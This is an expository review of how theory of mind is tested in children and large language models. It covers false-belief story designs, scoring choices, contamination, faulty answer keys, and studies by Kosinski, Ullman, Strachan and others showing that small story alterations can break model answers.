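# Testing theory of mind in large language models, and whether their explanations match their answers

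## Theory of mind, false-belief stories and model explanations

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others and to use them to predict or explain what others do. People use it when, for example, they see a colleague pat down a coat at the front door and guess that the colleague thinks the keys are in it. Psychologists have tested apes for this ability since the 1970s and children since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have given the same kinds of test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often also ask the models to explain their answers, hoping to learn how the models arrived at them.

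The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They called this system of inferences a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that, for example, hung too high overhead or lay outside the bars. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to lift heavy cement blocks out of a box.

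Premack and Woodruff favored the interpretation that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. Every object appeared in every scene, so she could not have been merely matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape. But this experiment alone could not rule out that Sarah had met similar problems in her daily life and picked the photograph that completed a familiar sequence. Much of the argument about language models concerns the same rival explanation, except that the models have far more familiar sequences to draw on.

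The meaning of the term has since drifted. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of specialists how they used it and found two senses: the ability itself, and a body of everyday knowledge about minds, such as that people act on what they believe. Using this knowledge may be only one of several ways to exercise the ability. They recommended calling the ability "mentalizing" and keeping "theory of mind" for the everyday knowledge. Research on language models mostly still uses "theory of mind" for the ability.

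### The classic stories

Most of the tests concern beliefs, particularly false ones. If Ann correctly thinks her keys are on the table, anyone who knows where the keys are can say where she will look without considering what she believes. The place she will look and the keys' actual location differ only when her belief is wrong. A false-belief task is therefore a story in which a character believes something untrue and the reader must answer from the character's point of view.

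Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known false-belief design, called unexpected transfer, in 1983. In the version retold in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes off to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The test question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

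The right answer is the cupboard. Maxi put the chocolate there and was out of the room when his mother moved it. Nobody has told him about the move, so he still believes the chocolate is in the cupboard. He wants it, and people look for what they want where they believe it to be. The chocolate's real location plays no part in the prediction.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) shortened the story so that autistic children could follow it. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally returns to look for it. Bloom and German (2000) note that this Sally-Anne test became the standard version.

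The other classic design is unexpected contents. A child sees a crayon box, says that it holds crayons, opens it and finds candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. Mary will think it holds crayons, because she can see only the outside and has no reason to suspect anything else. Researchers have tested language models with a written variant of this task. A bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it, but she reads the label, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. Unlike Maxi, whose information is out of date, Sam is wrong because her only evidence is misleading.

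Four- and five-year-olds often pass these tasks. Three-year-olds typically fail them by saying that Maxi will go to the drawer, where the chocolate really is. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that children moved from below chance to above chance over the preschool years, across countries and many variations of the task. Below-chance scores suggest a consistent error, because a child who had lost track of the story would guess and be right about half the time. Experimenters also ask control questions, such as where the chocolate is now and where Maxi put it, to check that the child has followed the story.

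Neither passing nor failing a false-belief test is easy to interpret. Bloom and German point out that the Sally-Anne test requires more than understanding that beliefs can be false. The child also has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both the old location and the new one. A child who understands false beliefs may still fail at one of these tasks.

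Passing a false-belief test can also overstate what a child understands. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes work by William Fabricius, who tested young children on a version of the Maxi story in which Maxi's belief is true. The chocolate is in the blue box, where Maxi left it, but the children say he will look in the green one. They appear to follow a cruder rule, that Maxi cannot see the chocolate, so he does not know where it is and will get it wrong. In the ordinary false-belief story, with only two places to look, that rule gives the correct answer every time. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues call it "perceptual access reasoning" in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*. On Fabricius's account, children do not grasp mental representation until six or seven, later than Wellman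 and colleagues' reading of the same kind of data suggests.

Whoever is right about the age, the finding explains why careful testers add a true-belief control, a closely matched story in which the character knows the truth. A test-taker that always gives the false-belief answer will fail this control.

The stories can also involve one character's belief about another's mental state. The order of a belief is the number of nested mental states: "Ann thinks the shop is shut" is first order, and "Ann thinks Bob thinks the shop is shut" is second order. Adding one event makes Sally-Anne a second-order story. On her way out, Sally glances back through the window and sees Anne move the marble to the box, but Anne does not notice. The reader is then asked where Anne expects Sally to look. The correct answer is the basket, because Anne thinks Sally believes the marble is still there. A reader who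 considers only Sally's own belief will answer "the box".

Second-order stories are for older children, and *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* covers those aged five to ten. Adults have limits too, and Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps of embedding are enough to make people uncomfortable. Higher-order stories strain memory and sentence parsing as well as the understanding of minds, so a failure at the fifth order is weaker evidence about theory of mind than a failure at the first.

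### Language models and the reasons they give

A language model takes in text and continues it, a word or part of a word at a time. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and adjusting its internal settings when the prediction is poor. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In a false-belief test, the tester gives the model the story and question in writing, without the dolls or crayon box used with children, and reads its reply. The training text probably includes many retellings of the Sally and Anne story with the correct answer, which the average four-year-old has not encountered.

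Researchers found some years ago that a model often does better on mathematics and logic problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. They got models to do this by showing them a few worked examples or by adding "let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought by default because their developers have trained them to do so by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, class OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 as reasoning models.

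A tester can also ask "why?" after the answer, to get an after-the-fact explanation. Psychologists do the same with children. In *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children*, a child who correctly predicted where a character named Scott would look for his gloves then had to justify the prediction, and earned extra credit for a good reason, such as "because that's where he thinks they are".

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and can draw on that text when answering, whereas an after-the-fact explanation comes too late to influence the answer. Studies sometimes have to mix the two. De Haan and colleagues scored the reasoning text as the explanation wherever a model displayed it. GPT-5, however, returned only summaries that often left out most of the reasoning, so they asked it a follow-up question about its motivation. Two models with the same explanation score may therefore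 have been scored on different kinds of explanation, one written before the answer and the other after it.

There are also two things to check in an explanation: whether it agrees with the answer, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. Suppose a model correctly answers that Sally will look in the basket, but gives as its reason that Sally saw Anne put the marble in the box. That reason supports "the box", so the explanation and the answer disagree. If the reason is instead that Sally did not see Anne move the marble, the two agree. The explanation would still be unfaithful if the model produced "basket" only because that word follows in so many retellings of the story, and then produced the sort of reason that usually goes with it. Anyone can judge agreement by reading the answer and explanation side by side, but that is not enough to judge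 faithfulness, which concerns a process inside the model.

### Matching answers and matching computations

The dispute over whether language models "have" theory of mind involves the same gap between an output and its source. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the dispute to ambiguity in the word "have". Suppose a person observes behaviour *A* and infers a mental state *M* through some computation *f*, while a model reads about the same behaviour and outputs *M′* through some computation *f′*. Hu and colleagues distinguish between behaviour-matching, which requires the same output (*M* = *M′*), and computation-matching, which requires the same computation (*f* = *f′*).

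They add a still stronger claim that people sometimes have in mind, that the shared computation is theory-like. On this view, a person has a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and uses it to infer the mental states that most likely caused an observed action. This is close to the narrower sense of "theory of mind" that Quesque and colleagues recommended. A language model that met the strongest claim would also meet the other two, but a perfect score on a set of stories shows only that the answers match on those stories.

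Multiplication makes the difference plain. Imagine a program that multiplies by looking up pairs of numbers in a table. Whenever it fails on a pair, somebody adds that pair and its product to the table. Its test scores rise steadily, and in a world where only a modest set of numbers ever came up it would eventually make no mistakes. At no point has it learned to multiply. If the question was whether it gives the products that people give, it passes. If the question was whether it has the algorithm, the rising score was never evidence. (People use lookup tables as well, as Hu and colleagues concede; few adults work out seven times eight. But an adult who meets an unfamiliar pair of numbers has something else to fall back on.)

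Their other analogy is the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead and not for the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer builds a robot with a single instruction to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes, and the engineer concludes that either the robot recognises itself or the test was never a valid test of self-recognition in people. Neither follows. The instruction explains the robot's behaviour better than self-recognition does, but children have no such instruction built in, so self-recognition remains a good explanation when they pass.

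Michal Kosinski faced a real version of the engineer's dilemma. After GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 false-belief tasks, he concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it in people. The robot example shows why neither has to be true. How much a pass tells us depends on how else the test-taker could have passed, and a program trained on a large share of the world's writing has different ways to pass than a child does. The analogy shows only that GPT-4's score is not enough to establish theory of mind. It provides no evidence about what the model computes, including whether it behaved like the robot.

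Hu and colleagues want evaluations to target computations, but psychologists have not settled what the computation *f* is in people. Besides the theory-like account, some hold that people simulate the other person with their own decision-making, and others that people map visible features fairly directly onto mental states. Hu and colleagues also say it is unclear what would make a pattern of activity in a network "the same" computation as one in a symbolic description of a mind. A researcher therefore cannot simply compare the model's computation with the human one.

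A researcher can change the cases and see whether the model still succeeds. In the same way, a pair of numbers missing from a lookup table would show whether a system is using the table or an algorithm. Hu and colleagues point to a benchmark called AGENT that works this way. A model may learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of going round a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the character saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier instead of around it.

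Researchers who care only about behaviour have reason to run many of the same experiments, even though their standard is very different in principle. De Haan and colleagues decline to distinguish between really having a skill and acting as if one had it. They still think it makes sense to say that a model's understanding is not real, provided that the lack shows up in its responses, such as when a small change to a story makes it fail.

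### Two requirements for a valid task

Concerns about what passing a theory-of-mind test shows predate language models. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti reviewed the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020) and found that most do not require the test-taker to represent another's mental state. They proposed two requirements that a task must meet to test this ability.

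One of them, which they called "non-merging", requires the character's mental state to differ from the test-taker's own. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a television remote. If two people believe the remote is on the sofa, and one says that the other thinks it is there, nobody can tell whether the answer came from the speaker's own belief or the other person's.

The other requirement, "mentalizing", is that no simpler process can explain success on the task. Someone who hears laughter and reports joy may only be recognising a familiar signal. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, give associative learning as an example of a simpler process that a task must rule out.

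*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* reports that in Quesque and Rossetti's analysis, false-belief stories meet both requirements, at least for people, as do the Strange Stories, short tales about matters such as sarcasm and double bluff. The popular Reading the Mind in the Eyes test does not meet both. It asks people to pick the word that best describes a photographed pair of eyes, which they can do by recognising and sorting expressions.

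The requirements need some adjustment for a language model, because non-merging presupposes that the test-taker has a view of its own, and it is not obvious that a model has one. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model information that a character lacks. In one of their conversations, a character named Kailey steps out for coffee while the others discuss Linda's golden retriever. The model receives the whole conversation, including the part that Kailey missed, and must then say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. If it mentions a golden retriever, it has confused its own information with Kailey's, whether or not it has a view of its own. The Sally-Anne and popcorn-bag tests already give the test-taker information that the character lacks.

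Mentalizing is the harder requirement to meet, because the shortcuts available to a model differ from the ones psychologists had in mind when they designed tests for children. Hu and colleagues describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen without keeping track of her at all, if it had only learned from its training text that forks are usually in kitchens. Kim and colleagues try to block a related shortcut by writing wrong options that share many words with the conversation, so a model that only matches words will tend to choose them. No single precaution covers every shortcut, and a task that requires mentalizing from a four-year-old may not require it from a model that has been trained on the same plot hundreds of times.

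A test score alone therefore does not show whether a model's answers are right for reasons that generalise, so that it would also be right about a story it has not seen before, or one in which a small change reverses the answer. Nor does it show whether any reasons the model gives match its answers and what produced them.

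## Writing the stories, scoring the answers and comparing with people

To test models on unfamiliar stories, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023; final version in *PNAS*, November 2024) used 40 new false-belief tasks, half about unexpected contents and half about unexpected transfer. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021. The models' training text dated from before September 2021, so it is unlikely to have included them.

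### Eight stories for one point

Each task consists of eight stories. In one task, the false-belief story is about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Three true-belief controls each remove a cause of Sam's mistake. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks inside. In another, the label correctly reads "popcorn". In the third, a cousin phones to say that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes it. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories to make the other four. The transfer tasks follow the same plan. In the false-belief story, John leaves a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. In the controls, John watches the move, Mark rings to tell him, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket.

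The controls detect other shortcuts besides always giving the false-belief answer. A model that repeats the label passes when the label is correct, but fails when Sam has looked inside or heard from her cousin. The swapped versions detect a model that tends to answer "chocolate" regardless of the story.

After each story, the model had to finish two sentences, in separate sessions so that it could not see its earlier reply. One was about the facts (Sam looks into the bag and sees that it is full of...) and the other was about the belief (Sam phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of...). Each task had 16 prompts, and Kosinski gave the point only if all 16 answers were right.

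Small models and models from before 2022 solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, and GPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, each solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. GPT-4 did better on unexpected contents tasks (90%) than on unexpected transfer tasks (60%). Without the controls, GPT-3-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo would both have scored 60%.

Kosinski put GPT-4 level with six-year-olds without giving children the same test. The children's figures come from the studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled, most of which scored answers more leniently. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the same journal, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) also asked for a wider set of controls to test rival explanations such as associative learning. Researchers who study animals build their case this way, over many experiments.

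### What a strict score means

A model that chose between "popcorn" and "chocolate" at random would get one belief prompt right half the time and all eight right once in 2⁸ = 256 attempts, on average. Each task also has eight factual prompts, so the model would solve a whole task once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts. Luck therefore can't plausibly explain how GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes a fairly accurate model look poor. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each story right, and its errors are independent, it solves a task of eight stories with probability *p*⁸. A score of 75% then means *p* is about 96%, and a score of 20% means *p* is about 82%. On those assumptions, GPT-4 and its predecessors differed much less in their accuracy on individual stories than in their overall scores.

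The assumptions are wrong, however. The eight stories share characters, objects and most of their sentences, so a model that fails one is likely to fail others for the same reason. If GPT-4 failed only one story in each task it failed, it got 97% of the stories right. If it failed all eight, it got 75% right. Models that scored 20% could have got anywhere from 20% to 90% of the stories right. Systematic errors can also push a strict score below chance. A model that always repeats the label answers half the belief prompts correctly in every contents task but never solves a task, while random guessing, with the same accuracy, would occasionally get all eight stories right.

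### Choosing an answer format

Kosinski used sentence completion because there were hundreds of thousands of replies to grade, and a program could grade the first word of each. People checked the irregular replies and accepted about 1% of them. Some of the rejected replies were not clearly wrong. For example, in one story a detective might believe that a container holds bullets or pills, and a model that wrote "valuable evidence" got no credit.

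Fixed options make grading easy but introduce biases. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) asked models whether statements were "true or false" and then whether the same statements were "false or true". Google's PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time with the first wording and 47% with the second. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" to every statement and scored 50%, because half the statements were true.

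Somebody has to read free-text answers, since they can include replies the tester did not foresee. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), five people shared the scoring. They double-coded a fifth of the sessions, agreed on over 95% of those replies and then discussed the rest. They also had to make rules as they went. For example, when asked whether a speaker believed an ironic remark, GPT models sometimes began with "yes" and then explained that the speaker did not believe it. The coders scored these replies by the explanation, not the opening "yes".

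A tester can also skip the written answer altogether. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. With an open-weight model, whose internal settings anyone can download, the tester can read these probabilities off. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did so for 41 open-weight models. They used 12 transfer stories in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is out during the move in half of the versions and present in the other half. The passage stops just before the location, either at "David thinks the wine is in the" or at a phrase about where David looks or goes. For each passage they computed

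log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge).

A positive number means that the model favours the garage, which is right if David was out and wrong if he was there.

Trott and colleagues derived two measures from the log odds. They called a model sensitive to the character's knowledge if its log odds were reliably lower when the character had seen the move. Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive. The second measure, accuracy, is stricter because the log odds must also fall on the correct side of zero. A model with log odds of 3 when David is out and 1 when he is present is sensitive, but it favours the garage both times and is right only half the time. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 74.5%. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about eight percentage points in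 accuracy. The 613 people who had each completed one passage for an earlier study scored 82.7%.

The human figure shows that 100% is not the normal adult score. The gap between people and models is less informative than it looks because the sample left out the leading commercial models. The wording of the prompt does not explain the gap. When Trott and colleagues put the same stories as questions to the 21 models trained to follow instructions, their average rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve.

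Probability scoring also has practical limits. Street and colleagues could not test Google's Gemini because Google did not give outsiders the necessary probabilities. The method also scores the model's first word, so a reasoning model cannot write its chain of thought before answering.

### Larger models and the word "thinks"

Averaging over false-belief and true-belief stories can hide opposite trends. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models and analysed the two kinds of story separately. Larger models did better on the false-belief stories and worse on the true-belief ones. Adults also find the true-belief versions slightly harder, but the difference is far smaller than it is for the models.

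One word causes much of the trouble. The table shows the accuracy of four sizes of OLMo 2 after initial training, before any training in following instructions.

| Story and final sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
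| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model scores very well on false-belief stories but far worse than guessing on true-belief ones, where it gets only 19% right. Its average over the two is 56%. If it had a 56% chance of getting each story right, independently, it would get both stories in a matched pair right about 32% of the time. The actual figure can be no higher than 19%, because every pair includes a true-belief story. The simple arithmetic for Kosinski's tasks is wrong when a model makes this sort of error.

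Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the pattern to how people use the verb. Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex *knows* Bo went. "Alex thinks Bo went" suggests doubt, or that Alex is mistaken. A model trained on a lot of such writing could learn to follow "thinks" with something untrue, regardless of the story. Trott and colleagues found that people also named the original location more often after "thinks", by about as much as the average model did. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than those of any of the 41 models.

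To check that the word "thinks" itself was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal activity of one model, the instruction-trained OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They recorded its activity on matched passages with and without "thinks", took the difference, and added it while the model processed a story not used to calculate that difference. On passages without "thinks", this raised accuracy for false beliefs and lowered it for true ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from one model and one contrast in wording.

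Later training changed the pattern but did not remove it. Training models to follow instructions made them better at false-belief stories that lacked the word "thinks". Reasoning training raised overall accuracy but made the models more dependent on the wording. However, the scoring did not let the reasoning models use a chain of thought, so this second result shows only which answer they favored before reasoning, and they might correct that answer in a chain of thought.

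Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that false-belief scores alone are not enough to credit a model with theory of mind, and that performance should stay high whether the belief is true or false. That seems right, but the standard is demanding if taken literally, because adults do not quite meet it either.

### Why GPT-4 failed to spot a faux pas

Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five tests: false belief, irony, hints, the Strange Stories and faux pas. About 50 people took each test, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter version) each took it in 15 separate chats during 2023. People and models all scored close to the maximum on false belief. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but clearly lower on faux pas. Llama 2, the weakest model overall, outscored people only on faux pas, where it got a perfect score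 in all but one chat.

In a faux pas story, a character says something hurtful without realising it. In one example, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the answer scored as correct is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but typically replied that the story did not specify whether Lisa knew.

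Strachan and colleagues considered three possible explanations for GPT-4's earlier answers: it could not infer what Lisa knew, it could not rank the possibilities, or it could identify the likeliest one but did not commit to it. To test these, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 then gave the expected answer every time, which points to the third explanation.

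In this follow-up, "didn't know" was the right answer for every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have scored 100%. The researchers therefore wrote new stories, each with three alternative endings. In one story, Michael, an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, has grown confident by the time he meets Amanda, a former classmate, at a reunion. Amanda says she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. Only the last remark suggests that she knows who he is.

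Nine hundred people answered one item each, and their answers shifted with the ending as expected, as did GPT-4's. When Amanda only asked about the bar, GPT-4 reasonably answered that it could not tell in 42 of 90 replies. Llama 2's answers were much the same for the question about the bar and the question about poetry, so its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a tendency to answer that the character did not know.

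The follow-up reversed the ranking of the two models on this test. It also raises doubts about the answer key, since the curtain story does not state what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the caution came from OpenAI's efforts to stop its models making unsupported claims. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

People also gave unexpected answers. Some said that nobody in a faux pas story had said something wrong, because the speaker had forgotten, so Strachan and colleagues scored only the question about what the speaker knew. They also gave 757 people altered false-belief stories that GPT models were known to fail, and people failed half of the alterations too. A tester who assumed that any adult would pass would have wrongly treated some of these errors as specific to the models.

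### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Street and colleagues tested much higher orders. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half of the statements are about mental states. The other half are about plain facts and are matched in length, to check that a wrong answer is not just a failure to parse a long sentence. Most researchers call an ordinary false-belief task first order, but Street and colleagues call it second order, so their sixth order is roughly what others call fifth.

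A model's answer was "true" or "false", whichever had the higher total probability when its different capitalisations were added together. The human data came from 29,259 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom judged a single statement.

| Order (as Street and colleagues count it) | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
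| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4's overall score does not differ significantly from the human one. Street and colleagues stress that GPT-4 did better than people at order 6, but with 56 answers per order that difference is not statistically significant, while the human advantage at order 5 is. Neither people's scores nor GPT-4's fall steadily as the order rises, and both are better at order 5 than at order 4, so it is hard to assume that a higher order is simply more difficult. Street and colleagues speculate that people switch to a different mental process at order 5. There are only 14 statements at each order, so I suspect the particular statements are a more likely cause, although Street and colleagues looked for oddities at order 4 and found none.

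Street and colleagues also used the majority answer of about 50 people as the human answer to each statement. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the majority answers would score 100%, even though the average person scored only 60%. GPT-4 therefore matched the majority vote of a crowd, and the table does not show how a typical adult would do.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a sample of Kim and colleagues' conversation test on newer leading models, which scored substantially higher than the older ones but still below people.

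### Leaked stories and patched failures

Contamination occurs when test items, often with their answers, appear in a model's training text. Strachan and colleagues looked for it by writing new items for the four tests that were already public. A model that had memorised the old items should do worse on the new ones. Only GPT-3.5 did, on the faux pas test, where it already scored near the bottom. Llama 2 did better on the new hinting items, but so did people, and that comparison suggests the new items were probably just easier.

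Strachan and colleagues concede that this check is weak for false-belief and faux pas stories, which all follow the same outline even when the names and objects are new. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data, which its developers publish, and did not find the 12 stories. They still suspect that the largest version had learned the general pattern of a false-belief test.

Published failures can also leak into training data. Once a paper lists stories that a model gets wrong, the model's developers can train the next version on them, and the failure goes away whether or not the model has learned anything general. In Hu and colleagues' multiplication table analogy, this is like filling in the missing pairs. A later model's success on those stories is therefore weak evidence of a general ability, and testers have to write new ones.

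### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes a model's correct answer is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. In *Evaluating GPT-4 Theory of Mind Capabilities*, Nathan Labenz and a co-author tested GPT-4 on 350 questions from ToMi, a 2019 collection of formulaic Sally-Anne stories. It got 282 right, or 80.6%. They read through the 68 misses and judged the answer key to be wrong in 27 of them. Leaving those out raises the score to 282 out of 323, or 87.3%. Only eight of the misses were cases where GPT-4 had followed the events correctly but still got a belief wrong. More often it had lost track of the scene, for instance by denying that people in a crawlspace could know what was in a cupboard.

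This correction could raise GPT-4's score but not lower it, because they checked the answer key only where GPT-4 disagreed with it. If GPT-4 matched a wrong answer in the key, that answer would still have counted as correct. A fair audit would check a random sample of all the questions, preferably before anyone has seen the model's answers.

Other researchers had already repaired part of ToMi. *Think Twice* (2023) uses a version with corrected labels on some second-order questions and clearer descriptions of where the containers are. BigToM, a set of more natural stories that GPT-4 wrote from templates, has also needed repairs. For *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), 510 people re-answered 600 of its items. Average agreement ranged from 68% to 94%, depending on the type of question. The researchers dropped all items with less than 90% agreement,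 which often had incoherent stories or debatable options. *Jev-ToM* (2026) leaves out 50 BigToM questions because the story never mentions the event the answer depends on. De Haan and colleagues also report scores from a corrected version.

Two papers that both report "BigToM accuracy" may therefore have used different questions. Dropping every item on which people disagree removes broken stories, but it can also remove hard ones, and it guarantees that people will do well on the rest.

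### Running the same test again

Models can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls the randomness in their choice of words, and Kosinski set it to zero, the minimum, for the main scores. He also ran the example stories 1,000 times each at a higher temperature. In the control where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, GPT-4 said "popcorn" 88.5% of the time and "chocolate" 11.5%. This counts as a pass under the scoring rule, although GPT-4 was less consistent here than in the other controls, where it gave the right answer almost every time.

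Strachan and colleagues' 15 chats per model serve the same purpose. Repeated runs show how stable a model's answers are on the stories in the test. To learn much about how it handles other stories, a tester needs to add stories rather than runs.

GPT-4's answers varied even at temperature zero. Labenz and a co-author took 20 questions that it had first got right and 20 that it had first got wrong, and asked each one ten times. It got the first group right 97% of the time and the second group 48% of the time, with many questions in the second group answered correctly about half the time.

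The researchers suspected that the odd settings were confusing GPT-4, so they replaced the names of people, objects and places with single letters and reran the questions it had missed. Excluding questions with faulty answer keys, its score rose from 87.3% to 97.5%, which means it corrected about 33 of 41 misses. But if GPT-4 corrects 48% of its misses when simply asked again, repeating the 41 questions unchanged would have corrected about 20 and raised the score to roughly 93%. The letters may well have helped, but more than half of the apparent gain could have come from retrying only the questions GPT-4 had missed.

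## Altering the stories to find shortcuts

Replacing the names in a story with letters doesn't change the right answer, but researchers also make small changes that reverse it. They keep the characters, the objects and most of the wording of a familiar test and change one fact. A model that works out what the character believes should then change its answer, whereas one that has only learned how such stories usually end will give the usual answer.

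Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the stories from the first version of Kosinski's study. He tested the GPT-3.5 model that had done best on the originals and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next words.

In the original popcorn story, where Sam can't see inside the bag and has only the "chocolate" label to read, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic and cut the sentence about Sam not being able to see inside. Sam still reads the label, but she has to look at the bag to do so, and the popcorn is in plain view. She can recognize popcorn, and people generally trust their eyes over a label, so she should believe that the bag holds popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

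Making the bag transparent did affect another answer. Ullman also had the model complete a passage saying that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating a certain food. In the original story, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 82% and "popcorn" 14%. With the transparent bag, it gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. This could mean that the model partly accounted for what Sam can see, or only that describing a bag full of popcorn makes the word "popcorn" more likely.

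Ullman had at first reported that the model got this sentence wrong too. He traced the mistake to a double space before "Sam finds the bag", which put "chocolate" ahead with 53%. Because a stray space can shift an answer that much, testers also need to measure how much answers shift after edits that should make no difference.

### Seven more changes

Ullman made three other changes to the popcorn story and four to the story in which John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the answer he counted as wrong. The last column gives this probability for the sentence about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

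| Change to the story | "Believes" or "thinks" | "Loves eating" or "will look" |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | 97% | 74% |
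| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

These scores for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, are now out of date, as are those for the GPT-4 and open-weight models that researchers tested on altered stories in 2023 and 2024. De Haan and colleagues tested 2025 reasoning models on a newly written set of seven such changes. The models passed most of them, but almost all the models failed the transfer stories in which the containers were transparent or "on" replaced "in".

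Some of Ullman's eight items are less clear than others. If Sam cannot read and cannot see into the bag, she has no reason to think it holds either popcorn or chocolate, so Ullman requires only that the model not predict she believes it holds chocolate. In the story about Mark, he and John come back together, and the text says they don't know what happened in the room while they were away. This is literally true of Mark, who moved the cat before he left, but it suggests that the two men are equally ignorant, and a person reading quickly might assume so.

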